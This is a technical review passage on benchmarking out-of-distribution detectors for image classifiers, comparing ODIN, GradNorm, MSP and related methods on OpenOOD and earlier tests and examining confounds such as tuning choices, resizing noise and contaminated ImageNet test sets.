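Researchers who introduce a detector usually choose their own networks, OOD images and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the tests in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD, fixes these choices in advance. ODIN scores lower than MSP in several OpenOOD tests, while GradNorm performs near chance in some and better than the energy score in others.

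### What OpenOOD fixes and what it leaves open

OpenOOD v1.5 has four main benchmarks, each with its own training data.

| Training data | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, three training runs | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
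| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18, three training runs | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet | One pretrained ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected images. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the training classes.

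For a detector with adjustable settings, the program can try every combination on a fixed list and keep the one with the highest AUROC on a separate set of tuning images. The OOD images in this set show different classes from those in the test sets. This is stricter than the 2017 procedure, which tuned ODIN on images from each OOD test set. But the tuning images come from the same collections as some of the test images, so tuning for CIFAR may favour settings that suit Tiny ImageNet photographs, and tuning for ImageNet may favour settings that suit OpenImage-O.

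The protocol does not settle which settings belong on the list, how to program a detector, or whether the chosen network suits it. The automatic search in OpenOOD's code is also off by default, so two researchers can run the same detector on the same benchmark with different settings.

Results from a shared protocol can show whether a published gain carries over to other networks and images, but not why it does or doesn't, because the network, the classes and the OOD images usually all change between benchmarks.

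### ODIN against the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10

In their abstract, Liang and colleagues report that ODIN consistently outperforms the baseline by a large margin. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, however, ODIN did much worse than the baseline. The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures for the standard network, with OOD images as the positive class for FPR95.

| OOD set | FPR95, MSP → ODIN | AUROC, MSP → ODIN |
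|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 53.08% → 77.00% | 87.19% → 82.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 43.27% → 75.38% | 88.87% → 83.55% |
| MNIST (far) | 23.64% → 23.82% | 92.63% → 95.24% |
| SVHN (far) | 25.82% → 68.61% | 91.46% → 84.58% |
| Textures (far) | 34.96% → 67.70% | 89.89% → 86.94% |
| Places365 (far) | 42.47% → 70.34% | 88.92% → 85.07% |
| Average | 37.21% → 63.81% | 89.83% → 86.26% |

ODIN had the highest AUROC of any detector only on MNIST, and even there its FPR95 was slightly worse than MSP's. ODIN's FPR95 worsened most on SVHN.

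Ranking images by the top logit approximates ODIN at a high temperature without a perturbation, so it gives a rough idea of what caused the losses. In the results Park and colleagues list, switching from MSP to the top logit raises FPR95 by 11 points but barely changes AUROC. Switching from the top logit to ODIN raises FPR95 by another 16 points and lowers AUROC by 3.6. If the search chose a high temperature for ODIN, the perturbation probably caused most of the losses. That would fit Chen and colleagues' claim that the upward step raises confidence on the wrong images.

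The near-OOD and far-OOD averages in the table match the results that Zhang and colleagues published, so they do not come from a new test of ODIN. Park and colleagues also mark their ODIN figures as copied from that paper. Three papers therefore report ODIN's poor result on this network, but they all rely on one experiment. Chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the result, though, because ODIN's near-OOD AUROC was 5.2 points lower than MSP's, while its standard deviation over the three runs was 1.85 points.

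In a separate 2025 test, Chen and colleagues ran ODIN on LRR, the CIFAR-10 network chosen for its robustness to image corruptions. ODIN did even worse on this network, with an average FPR95 of 68.73% and an AUROC of 78.77%, compared with 32.85% and 91.63% for MSP. Its AUROC was again higher than MSP's on MNIST (95.09% against 94.07%) and far lower on SVHN (66.60% against 90.89%).

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

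ODIN does better on OpenOOD's other benchmarks, but only on far-OOD images. Each cell below gives the near-OOD and then the far-OOD AUROC, in per cent, as Zhang and colleagues report them.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Top logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
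| Energy score | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.12 / 95.51 | 77.15 / 85.67 | 77.28 / 92.33 | 70.77 / 85.51 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |

ODIN did worse than MSP on near-OOD images in all four benchmarks and better on far-OOD images in three. Its largest gain over MSP was 4.2 points, on far-OOD images for ImageNet, but the top logit, which needs no gradient, gained 4.3 points on the same images. The top logit beat ODIN in seven of the eight comparisons, all except far-OOD images for ImageNet-200. These results give little reason to use the perturbation as well as a high temperature.

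Generalized ODIN shows the same contrast more strongly. It beat MSP on far-OOD images in every benchmark, by up to 7.9 points, but did worse on near-OOD images in three of the four. Because it also trains a new last layer, the table does not show what its perturbation contributed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector with one layer and with several. Both versions did worse than MSP in all eight comparisons. The multi-layer version, which is closer to the original design, did worse than the single-layer one every time. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 46.31%, below chance.

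Park and colleagues report that ODIN and MSP have similar AUROCs averaged over the four benchmarks (84.12% and 84.35%), but ODIN has a higher FPR95 (56.24% versus 48.73%). The search picks settings by AUROC, while the 2017 tests picked them by FPR95, and this difference may have widened the FPR95 gap.

In a new test on four other ImageNet networks, Park and colleagues left out ODIN but included the top logit. Its average AUROC was higher than MSP's on all four:

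| Network | MSP | Top logit |
|---|---|---|
| RegNet | 88.05% | 92.59% |
| DenseNet | 79.80% | 82.80% |
| Wide ResNet | 83.19% | 84.89% |
| ResNeXt | 82.00% | 85.02% |

These 2026 results suggest that the benefit of a high temperature on ImageNet carries over to other convolutional networks. They provide no evidence about the perturbation.

### Which version of ODIN each comparison tested

Benchmark tables use the name ODIN for detectors with different settings. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues ran ODIN at T = 1000 without the perturbation, so their table groups it with the methods that use the network's output and lists GradNorm as the only gradient-based method.

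The table shows the average FPR95 and AUROC over the four OOD sets, with ID images as the positive class.

| Detector | ResNetv2-101 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.96% / 79.29% | 64.47% / 82.11% |
| ODIN with ε = 0 | 72.99% / 82.56% | 53.18% / 87.04% |
| Energy score | 71.03% / 82.74% | 51.29% / 87.30% |
| GradNorm | 54.70% / 86.31% | 41.00% / 88.07% |

ODIN beat MSP on both networks. Temperature scaling lowered FPR95 by 4.0 points on the ResNet and 11.3 points on the DenseNet. ODIN nearly tied with the energy score, as expected. This version of ODIN ranks images much as the top logit does, and the energy score is also close to the top logit when one class dominates.

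OpenOOD's settings for ODIN include two perturbation step sizes (ε), 0.0014 and 0.0028, but not zero. Its ODIN results therefore include a perturbation even where none would have been better. If the settings had included ε = 0 with T = 1, ODIN could have matched MSP on the tuning images.

The two step sizes may also be too large for some networks. *odin pytorch*, the instructions for Liang's program, recommends a separate value for each network and OOD set. Nearly all the values for a DenseNet are 0.0014 or 0.0028. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the values for the five sets of photographs are between 0 and 0.0011. OpenOOD's ResNet-18 is closer in design to the Wide ResNet than to the DenseNet, so even the smaller step size may be too large for it, if both programs measure ε in the same units. OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 result is good evidence against using ODIN with these standard settings,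 but it does not prove that every upward step makes detection worse.

For their tests on small images, Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.004, the largest value in the 2017 search. With a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN's average AUROC over four OOD sets was 75.3%, compared with 71.9% for MSP. Almost all of the gain came from cropped LSUN, where AUROC rose from 82.1% to 95.1%. On the other three sets, SVHN, Places365 and Textures, ODIN averaged 68.7% and MSP 68.5%. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, ODIN was still ahead without cropped LSUN, at 90.1% compared with 87.8%. Including cropped LSUN in a benchmark can therefore make ODIN look much better.

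### GradNorm's dependence on the network

GradNorm's results vary even more than ODIN's. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Huang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 93.1% on a ResNet-20, while Zhang and colleagues measured 57.6% on far-OOD images with a ResNet-18. The choice of OOD sets explains little of this difference. Both tests included SVHN, Places365 and Textures, and on these three sets alone GradNorm averaged 90.9% in Huang and colleagues' test, ahead of MSP's 87.8%.

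The failure probably comes from the feature norm, which GradNorm multiplies by the prediction's distance from the uniform distribution. If only the predicted class has a probability above 1/C, that distance is

Σ_j |p_j − 1/C| = 2 · (p_max − 1/C)

where p_max is the top probability. On its own, this factor would rank such images exactly as MSP does. MSP reached about 90% on the same ResNet-18, so multiplying by the feature norm must have ruined a good ranking.

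The feature norm can easily outweigh the output factor, which varies little among confident predictions. In a ten-class network, the output factor is 1.6 for an image with a top probability of 0.9 and 1.8 for one with a top probability of 1, so the first image scores higher if its feature norm is 13% larger. GradNorm's AUROC of 55% to 58% therefore suggests that many OOD images had larger features than CIFAR-10 images on this network, although GradNorm relies on OOD images having smaller features.

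Park and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Removing the feature norm completely improved MSP on CIFAR-10 but barely changed its AUROC on ImageNet-200 (87.7% compared with 87.4%). GradNorm did worse than MSP on ImageNet-200 too.

GradNorm does much better with the ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet. Its far-OOD AUROC of 90.25% is higher than those of MSP, ODIN and the energy score, but it is three points behind MSP on near-OOD images. ImageNet-200 uses the same OOD sets, so the OOD images cannot explain why GradNorm trails MSP there by 5.9 points on far-OOD images and 10.6 on near-OOD images. The networks differ in depth, number of classes and training, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

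Changing how a network is trained can reverse the result even when the architecture stays the same. Zhang and colleagues ran GradNorm on ResNet-50 networks trained with different data augmentation methods. They used a test they call full-spectrum detection, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID data. A good detector should accept these images. Each cell gives the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in per cent.

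| Training method | MSP | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.79 / 72.32 | 62.70 / 83.49 |
| StyleAugment | 62.09 / 74.37 | 65.27 / 81.62 |
| RandAugment | 61.36 / 72.07 | 63.27 / 76.08 |
| AugMix | 63.14 / 74.62 | 67.10 / 81.29 |
| DeepAugment | 63.51 / 75.40 | 65.66 / 76.27 |
| PixMix | 62.51 / 73.47 | 61.07 / 70.00 |
| RegMixup | 61.32 / 72.87 | 61.86 / 79.98 |

On far-OOD images, GradNorm scored 11 points higher than MSP with standard training but 3.5 points lower with PixMix. MSP's results varied by less than four points across all seven networks. On near-OOD images with standard training, GradNorm scored below MSP in the ordinary test but above it when the altered images were added. Adding them lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC by 15 points and GradNorm's by 10, so GradNorm seems less likely to flag a change of appearance as a new class.

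Switching to a transformer can also change how detectors rank. Zhang and colleagues compared several strong post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T. ASH and ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values, did best on the ResNet. Both did much worse on the transformers, although the transformers classify about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet. RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, did better on the transformers.

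The researchers do not discuss GradNorm in that comparison, but its formula suggests a possible problem with ViTs. A ViT normalises its features just before the last layer, which removes much of the variation in their size. The feature norm should then differ less between ID and OOD images, so GradNorm would rely mostly on the output probabilities. Confirming this would require a test on such a network.

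Results can differ just as sharply between convolutional networks. In tests by Park and colleagues, ASH had an average AUROC of 88.93% on ResNeXt, compared with 82.00% for MSP, but only 78.22% on RegNet, where MSP reached 88.05%. A result on one ImageNet network is therefore weak evidence of how GradNorm, or any other detector that depends on feature size, will perform on another.

### Images of skin disease

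*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* tests detection on skin images rather than everyday photographs. The researchers used ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 on six of the eight diagnoses and held out the other two, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, as unknown diseases. As a second kind of OOD data, they used images from SD-198, which were taken mostly with digital cameras and mobile phones.

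For each of the two kinds of OOD data, ODIN was tuned on the other kind, so its settings were never chosen using the test images. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| OOD images | Settings | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-198 | T = 10, ε = 0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Dermatofibroma | T = 5, ε = 0.0002 | 80.9 | 72.3 |
| Vascular lesions | T = 5, ε = 0.0002 | 73.2 | 65.3 |

The SD-198 result is for temperature scaling alone, which made no real difference. ODIN lowered AUROC by about eight points on the unknown diseases. The images of those diseases come from the same collection as the training data, so the test resembles the near-OOD comparisons in which ODIN also does badly.

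The researchers suggest that the perturbation blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another. When they tuned on the unknown diseases, the best settings were T = 10 with no perturbation, so the harm probably came from the perturbation rather than from a moderately high temperature. A perturbation chosen to detect a change of camera thus seems to have made new diseases harder to detect.

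The test is small, with 253 images of dermatofibroma and 225 of vascular lesions. For the darkest skin tones, ODIN raised AUROC from 74.9% to 86.3% on dermatofibroma and from 77.0% to 89.4% on vascular lesions, the opposite of the overall result. But these subgroups had only ten and nine OOD images, respectively, too few to tell whether ODIN works differently on darker skin.

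## Faults in the test images and the tuning

ODIN beat MSP in every pairing of the 2017 tests but fell behind it on much of OpenOOD. Part of the original gain may therefore come from a confound in the test setup rather than from the method itself. Later researchers found several possible confounds in how papers tune detectors and assemble OOD images. Some favour ODIN over MSP, while others distort the results of every detector.

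### Settings chosen for each OOD set

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from each OOD set and tested it on the rest of the same set. No image appeared in both groups, but the tuning still fitted ODIN's settings to the collection used for testing. In practice, nobody knows in advance what kind of unfamiliar image a network will receive.

This procedure favours ODIN over MSP, which has no settings to tune. It also favours any other detector tuned on OOD images, such as the original Mahalanobis detector. GradNorm's final version has nothing to tune, although Huang and colleagues compared its design choices on their test sets.

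The table lists the values of ε that Liang and colleagues chose. The temperature was 1000 unless the table gives another value.

| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0026 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
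| LSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 | 0.0026 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 (T = 1) | 0.0032 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 (T = 1) | 0.0032 |

On cropped LSUN, the Wide ResNets, like the DenseNets, needed no step for CIFAR-10 and the largest step in the table for CIFAR-100. The values 0.0005 and 0.0011 are also strange, because the paper describes a search over multiples of 0.0002. The search for that network was apparently finer than described.

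### How much the choice of tuning set matters

Liang and colleagues argue that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". Using networks trained on CIFAR-10, they applied the settings chosen on each OOD set to all the others. With the DenseNet, every OOD set except cropped LSUN led to the same settings. The settings chosen on cropped LSUN raised FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%.

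Averages over the five sets of photographs show how much this matters overall:

| Detector and tuning | FPR95, DenseNet | FPR95, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.1% | 39.0% |
| ODIN, tuned on the same set | 6.2% | 21.9% |
| ODIN, tuned on noise | 7.3% | 25.2% |
| ODIN, tuned on another set of photographs (average) | 8.4% | 25.0% |
| ODIN, tuned on the least suitable set for each test | 11.7% | 29.2% |

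Tuning on the target set lowered FPR95 by only two or three points compared with tuning on another set of photographs. ODIN's gain over MSP was 31 points on the DenseNet and 17 on the Wide ResNet, so target tuning explains only a small part of it. Settings chosen on random noise worked nearly as well. The least suitable tuning sets reduced ODIN's gain by 18% on the DenseNet and 42% on the Wide ResNet. The choice of tuning set therefore mattered, but ODIN beat MSP with every set.

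This defence covers only CIFAR-10 networks and OOD sets that differ clearly from CIFAR. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-80, the search gave T = 1 and ε = 0.0002 against CIFAR-20, but T = 1000 and ε = 0.0022 against resized Tiny ImageNet. Liang and colleagues report no results for using the settings tuned on one of these OOD sets to detect the other. The tests on skin images suggest that such a mismatch can harm detection, since ODIN did worse than MSP on new diseases after tuning on images from other cameras. On CIFAR-10, ODIN also lost most of its advantage when Hsu and colleagues chose ε without any OOD images.

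### Tuning and testing on different datasets

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a stricter procedure called OD-test, which uses three datasets:

1. The researchers train a network on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. They choose the detector's settings and threshold to separate the source images from a second dataset.
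3. They measure how accurately the detector separates new source images from a third dataset, which played no part in the tuning.
4. They repeat this for all compatible combinations and average the results.

Shafaei and colleagues ran every detector on 308 combinations of three datasets. For comparison, they also ran each one on 46 pairs of datasets, using the same OOD dataset for tuning and testing. Each test weights ID and OOD images equally, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

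An ordinary classifier trained to tell the source images from the second dataset was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third, because it had learned the differences between one particular pair. The ordinary two-dataset test generally exaggerated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the OOD images. ODIN has little of this freedom because it adjusts only a temperature, a step size and a threshold.

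ODIN consistently did best on the larger and more complex images, ahead of a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Its advantage over MSP therefore did not depend on tuning and testing with the same OOD dataset. But all the methods averaged only between 60% and 78% accuracy on these images, and Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none was reliable enough for practical use.

These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC, because OD-test also sets the threshold on one OOD dataset and applies it to another. Suppose source images score between 0.6 and 0.9, noise scores below 0.2 and unfamiliar photographs score between 0.4 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 separates the source images perfectly from the noise but accepts all the photographs. The AUROC against the photographs would be 100%, but the accuracy would be 50%.

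OD-test does not show whether the gradient-based perturbation contributed to ODIN's lead. Shafaei and colleagues searched the range of settings that the ODIN paper suggests, which includes ε = 0 (no perturbation), and their averages do not separate the effect of the perturbation from that of temperature.

Their results also cast doubt on the datasets. A detector that compared an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training image had a higher average accuracy than the softmax threshold. The detector used no trained network, so many of the datasets must differ in ways that have little to do with recognising objects.

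### Noise left by faulty resizing

In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found artificial noise in the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images that Liang released with ODIN, which they attributed to an incorrect resizing procedure. To shrink a photograph properly, a program has to blend the original pixels that each new pixel replaces. If it picks out single pixels instead, smooth surfaces become speckled and edges become jagged. CIFAR images do not have this fault, so a detector can separate the two groups without recognising anything in them.

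To measure the effect, Tack and colleagues built a detector that uses no classifier. It computes an image's total variation, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)², summed over all neighbouring pairs

A row of four pixels with values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a total variation of 0.03, while a row with values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 has a total variation of 0.50. The detector's score is the absolute difference between an image's total variation and the average for the training images. A large difference indicates an OOD image.

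They also used a standard resizing function to make corrected versions of the two sets. The table gives AUROC in per cent with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The MSP results come from a ResNet-18 with ordinary training.

| OOD set | Total variation | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized set | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet, original resized set | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8 | 87.4 |
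| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 |

Measuring how rough an image looked detected out-of-distribution images better than a trained classifier's confidence did on the original resized sets, but no better than chance on the corrected sets. It was also nearly useless on CIFAR-100, which did not have the resizing fault.

ODIN's 2017 results look less impressive beside these figures. With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 95.4% on resized LSUN and 92.1% on resized Tiny ImageNet, about the same as total variation. With the DenseNet, ODIN did clearly better, at 99.2% and 98.5%. The comparison shows that these two sets cannot be used to distinguish a detector of unfamiliar objects from a detector of bad resizing, though it does not show that ODIN detected the noise.

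The fault helped other detectors too. A method that predicts how far an image has been rotated, and uses no ODIN-style gradient step, fell from 89.2% on the original LSUN set to 77.7% on the corrected one, and from 90.5% to 83.2% on ImageNet. MSP lost only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet. If ODIN is more sensitive to the noise than MSP, the fault inflated its reported gain over MSP, but Tack and colleagues did not run ODIN on the corrected sets.

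The corrected sets also contain different photographs from the originals, which came from the test images of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. Tack and colleagues took 10,000 images from LSUN's training set and another 10,000 from 26 ImageNet classes, leaving out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Some of the fall in the scores could therefore come from the change in subject matter. Shrinking the same photographs in both ways and running ODIN and MSP on each version would isolate the effect of the noise.

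Resizing can't explain all of ODIN's gain, because the headline result came from Tiny ImageNet images that were cropped rather than shrunk. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN lowered FPR95 by about 51 points on the two cropped sets and by 35 to 39 points on the three resized ones. But cropping also makes the test images differ from CIFAR images because, as Liang and colleagues note, a small patch contains only local detail, while a CIFAR image usually shows a whole object.

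The fault also affects the evidence for two of ODIN's successors, the original Mahalanobis detector and Generalized ODIN, which both had large gains on resized Tiny ImageNet. GradNorm's main tests used larger photographs from other collections, so the fault does not affect their results.

### Familiar objects in the ImageNet test sets

Larger photographs have a different problem. Many ImageNet classes are everyday objects, so a photograph from another collection often contains one. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and set aside unclear cases.

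| OOD set | Share with an ImageNet object | Use in tests of gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | GradNorm's main test |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | OpenOOD, near-OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | GradNorm's main test and OpenOOD, far-OOD |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | OpenOOD, far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | GradNorm's main test and OpenOOD, far-OOD |

Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Places has a hayfield class, for example, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture of stripes.

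A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts an error. If a share p of the OOD set is really in-distribution, then

measured FPR95 = p · a + (1 − p) · f

where a is the share of these mislabelled images that the detector accepts and f is its true FPR95. On Places, a detector that accepted 95% of the familiar objects and rejected every truly unfamiliar image would still have a measured FPR95 of about 57%.

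The error can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector A accepts 90% of the familiar objects and 20% of the truly unfamiliar images, while detector B accepts 60% and 40%. On Places, A's measured FPR95 would be 61.7% and B's would be 51.9%, so B would look better even though it accepts twice as many of the truly unfamiliar images.

In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer recognised some oranges in the background of a photograph of a flying fox. Its confidence exceeded the threshold, so the benchmark recorded a failure. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark recorded a success.

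They then removed the mislabelled images from their samples and retested a vision transformer. On Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 for MSP and 26.3 for the Mahalanobis detector, apparently in percentage points. On Species, a collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2. The mislabelled images had therefore hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage. These figures do not measure what an input perturbation contributes, and the study tested neither ODIN nor GradNorm.

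### What contamination could mean for GradNorm and ODIN

Any effect on GradNorm's headline result is therefore an inference. In that test, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 22.3 points better than MSP's. Three of the four OOD sets came from Places, Textures and iNaturalist. Images of familiar objects in those sets could account for at most 21.9 points of such a gap, and only if one detector accepted all of them and the other accepted none. The real effect is probably much smaller, and it could have reduced GradNorm's lead.

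Familiar objects are much rarer in OpenOOD's far-OOD sets for ImageNet than in Places, and GradNorm still had a higher AUROC than MSP on those sets. GradNorm's advantage on that network therefore does not seem to depend on heavily contaminated test sets.

Contamination matters more for OpenOOD's near-OOD results. If ID images mislabelled as OOD score like other ID images, a random ID image scores higher than one of them only half the time. With 41.6% contamination, as in SSB-hard, a true AUROC of 80% becomes 0.584 × 80% + 0.416 × 50% = 67.5%, and a real difference of ten points between two detectors shrinks to less than six. This can make a good method look ordinary, but it can't by itself make the better detector score lower than the worse one. It therefore wouldn't explain why ODIN does slightly worse than MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet, unless the two detectors score the mislabelled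 images differently.

To avoid this problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, the other near-OOD set that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. They checked every image themselves and discarded any that showed, or might show, an ImageNet object. They used NINCO to test ranking images by their top logit, which is close to ODIN at a high temperature without a perturbation. This ranking had a lower FPR95 than MSP on all nine networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, before training on the 1,000 classes. It had a lower FPR95 on only three of the twelve networks without pretraining. On the ResNet-50, FPR95 was 74.3% with the top logit and 72.4% with MSP.

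On clean images, then, the benefit of a high temperature depended strongly on pretraining. ImageNet-21K contains some of NINCO's supposedly unfamiliar classes, but this overlap does not seem to explain the dependence, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between those classes and the rest.

A test set without familiar objects can still contain other confounds. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) warns that a test set with few images or classes, or one collected differently from ImageNet, can contain hidden differences in appearance that detectors exploit. NINCO may have this weakness, because more than half of its 64 classes come from wildlife photographs on iNaturalist. *ImageNet-OOD* instead draws its images from ImageNet-21K and excludes classes whose relation to the 1,000 training classes is ambiguous.

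### Noise images in an average

Synthetic noise can distort results in another way. Two of the seven OOD sets in ODIN's main tests were random noise, and ODIN accepted almost none of it as in-distribution. Liang and colleagues list each set separately, but an average over all seven sets differs greatly from an average over the five sets of photographs. Each cell gives the average FPR95 of MSP, then that of ODIN.

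| Network and training data | Photographs only | Photographs and noise |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 37.1% → 6.1% | 31.6% → 4.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 39.0% → 21.9% | 28.1% → 15.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.5% → 34.5% | 81.6% → 24.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.9% → 50.6% | 83.2% → 36.3% |

Including noise improved ODIN's average on all four networks, but it widened ODIN's lead over MSP only on the two CIFAR-100 networks. There, MSP accepted nearly all the noise, and the lead grew from 43 to 57 points on the DenseNet and from 26 to 47 on the Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, MSP also rejected most of the noise, so the lead shrank from 31 to 27 points on the DenseNet and from 17 to 12 on the Wide ResNet.

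An average can also hide the most important result. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-80, the average FPR95 over all eight OOD sets is 84.8% for MSP and 33.7% for ODIN. But on CIFAR-20, the only set drawn from the same dataset as the training images, ODIN improves on MSP by just three points.

GradNorm's main test contained no synthetic noise, so its headline average does not have this problem. For other detectors, the effect depends on how well each one handles noise, and using gradients does not guarantee an advantage.

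Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend testing detectors on synthetic images but leaving the results out of averages. They treat each kind of synthetic image as a separate test, which a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some detectors that do well on photographs fail these tests badly. For example, a camera fault could easily produce plain black, white or grey images. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every such image, while MSP accepted none.

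By this standard, ODIN's results on noise are a strength, since it passed on all four networks in the table. But it failed with a deeper and narrower Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-80, where it accepted 10.7% of the Gaussian noise and 48.6% of the uniform noise.
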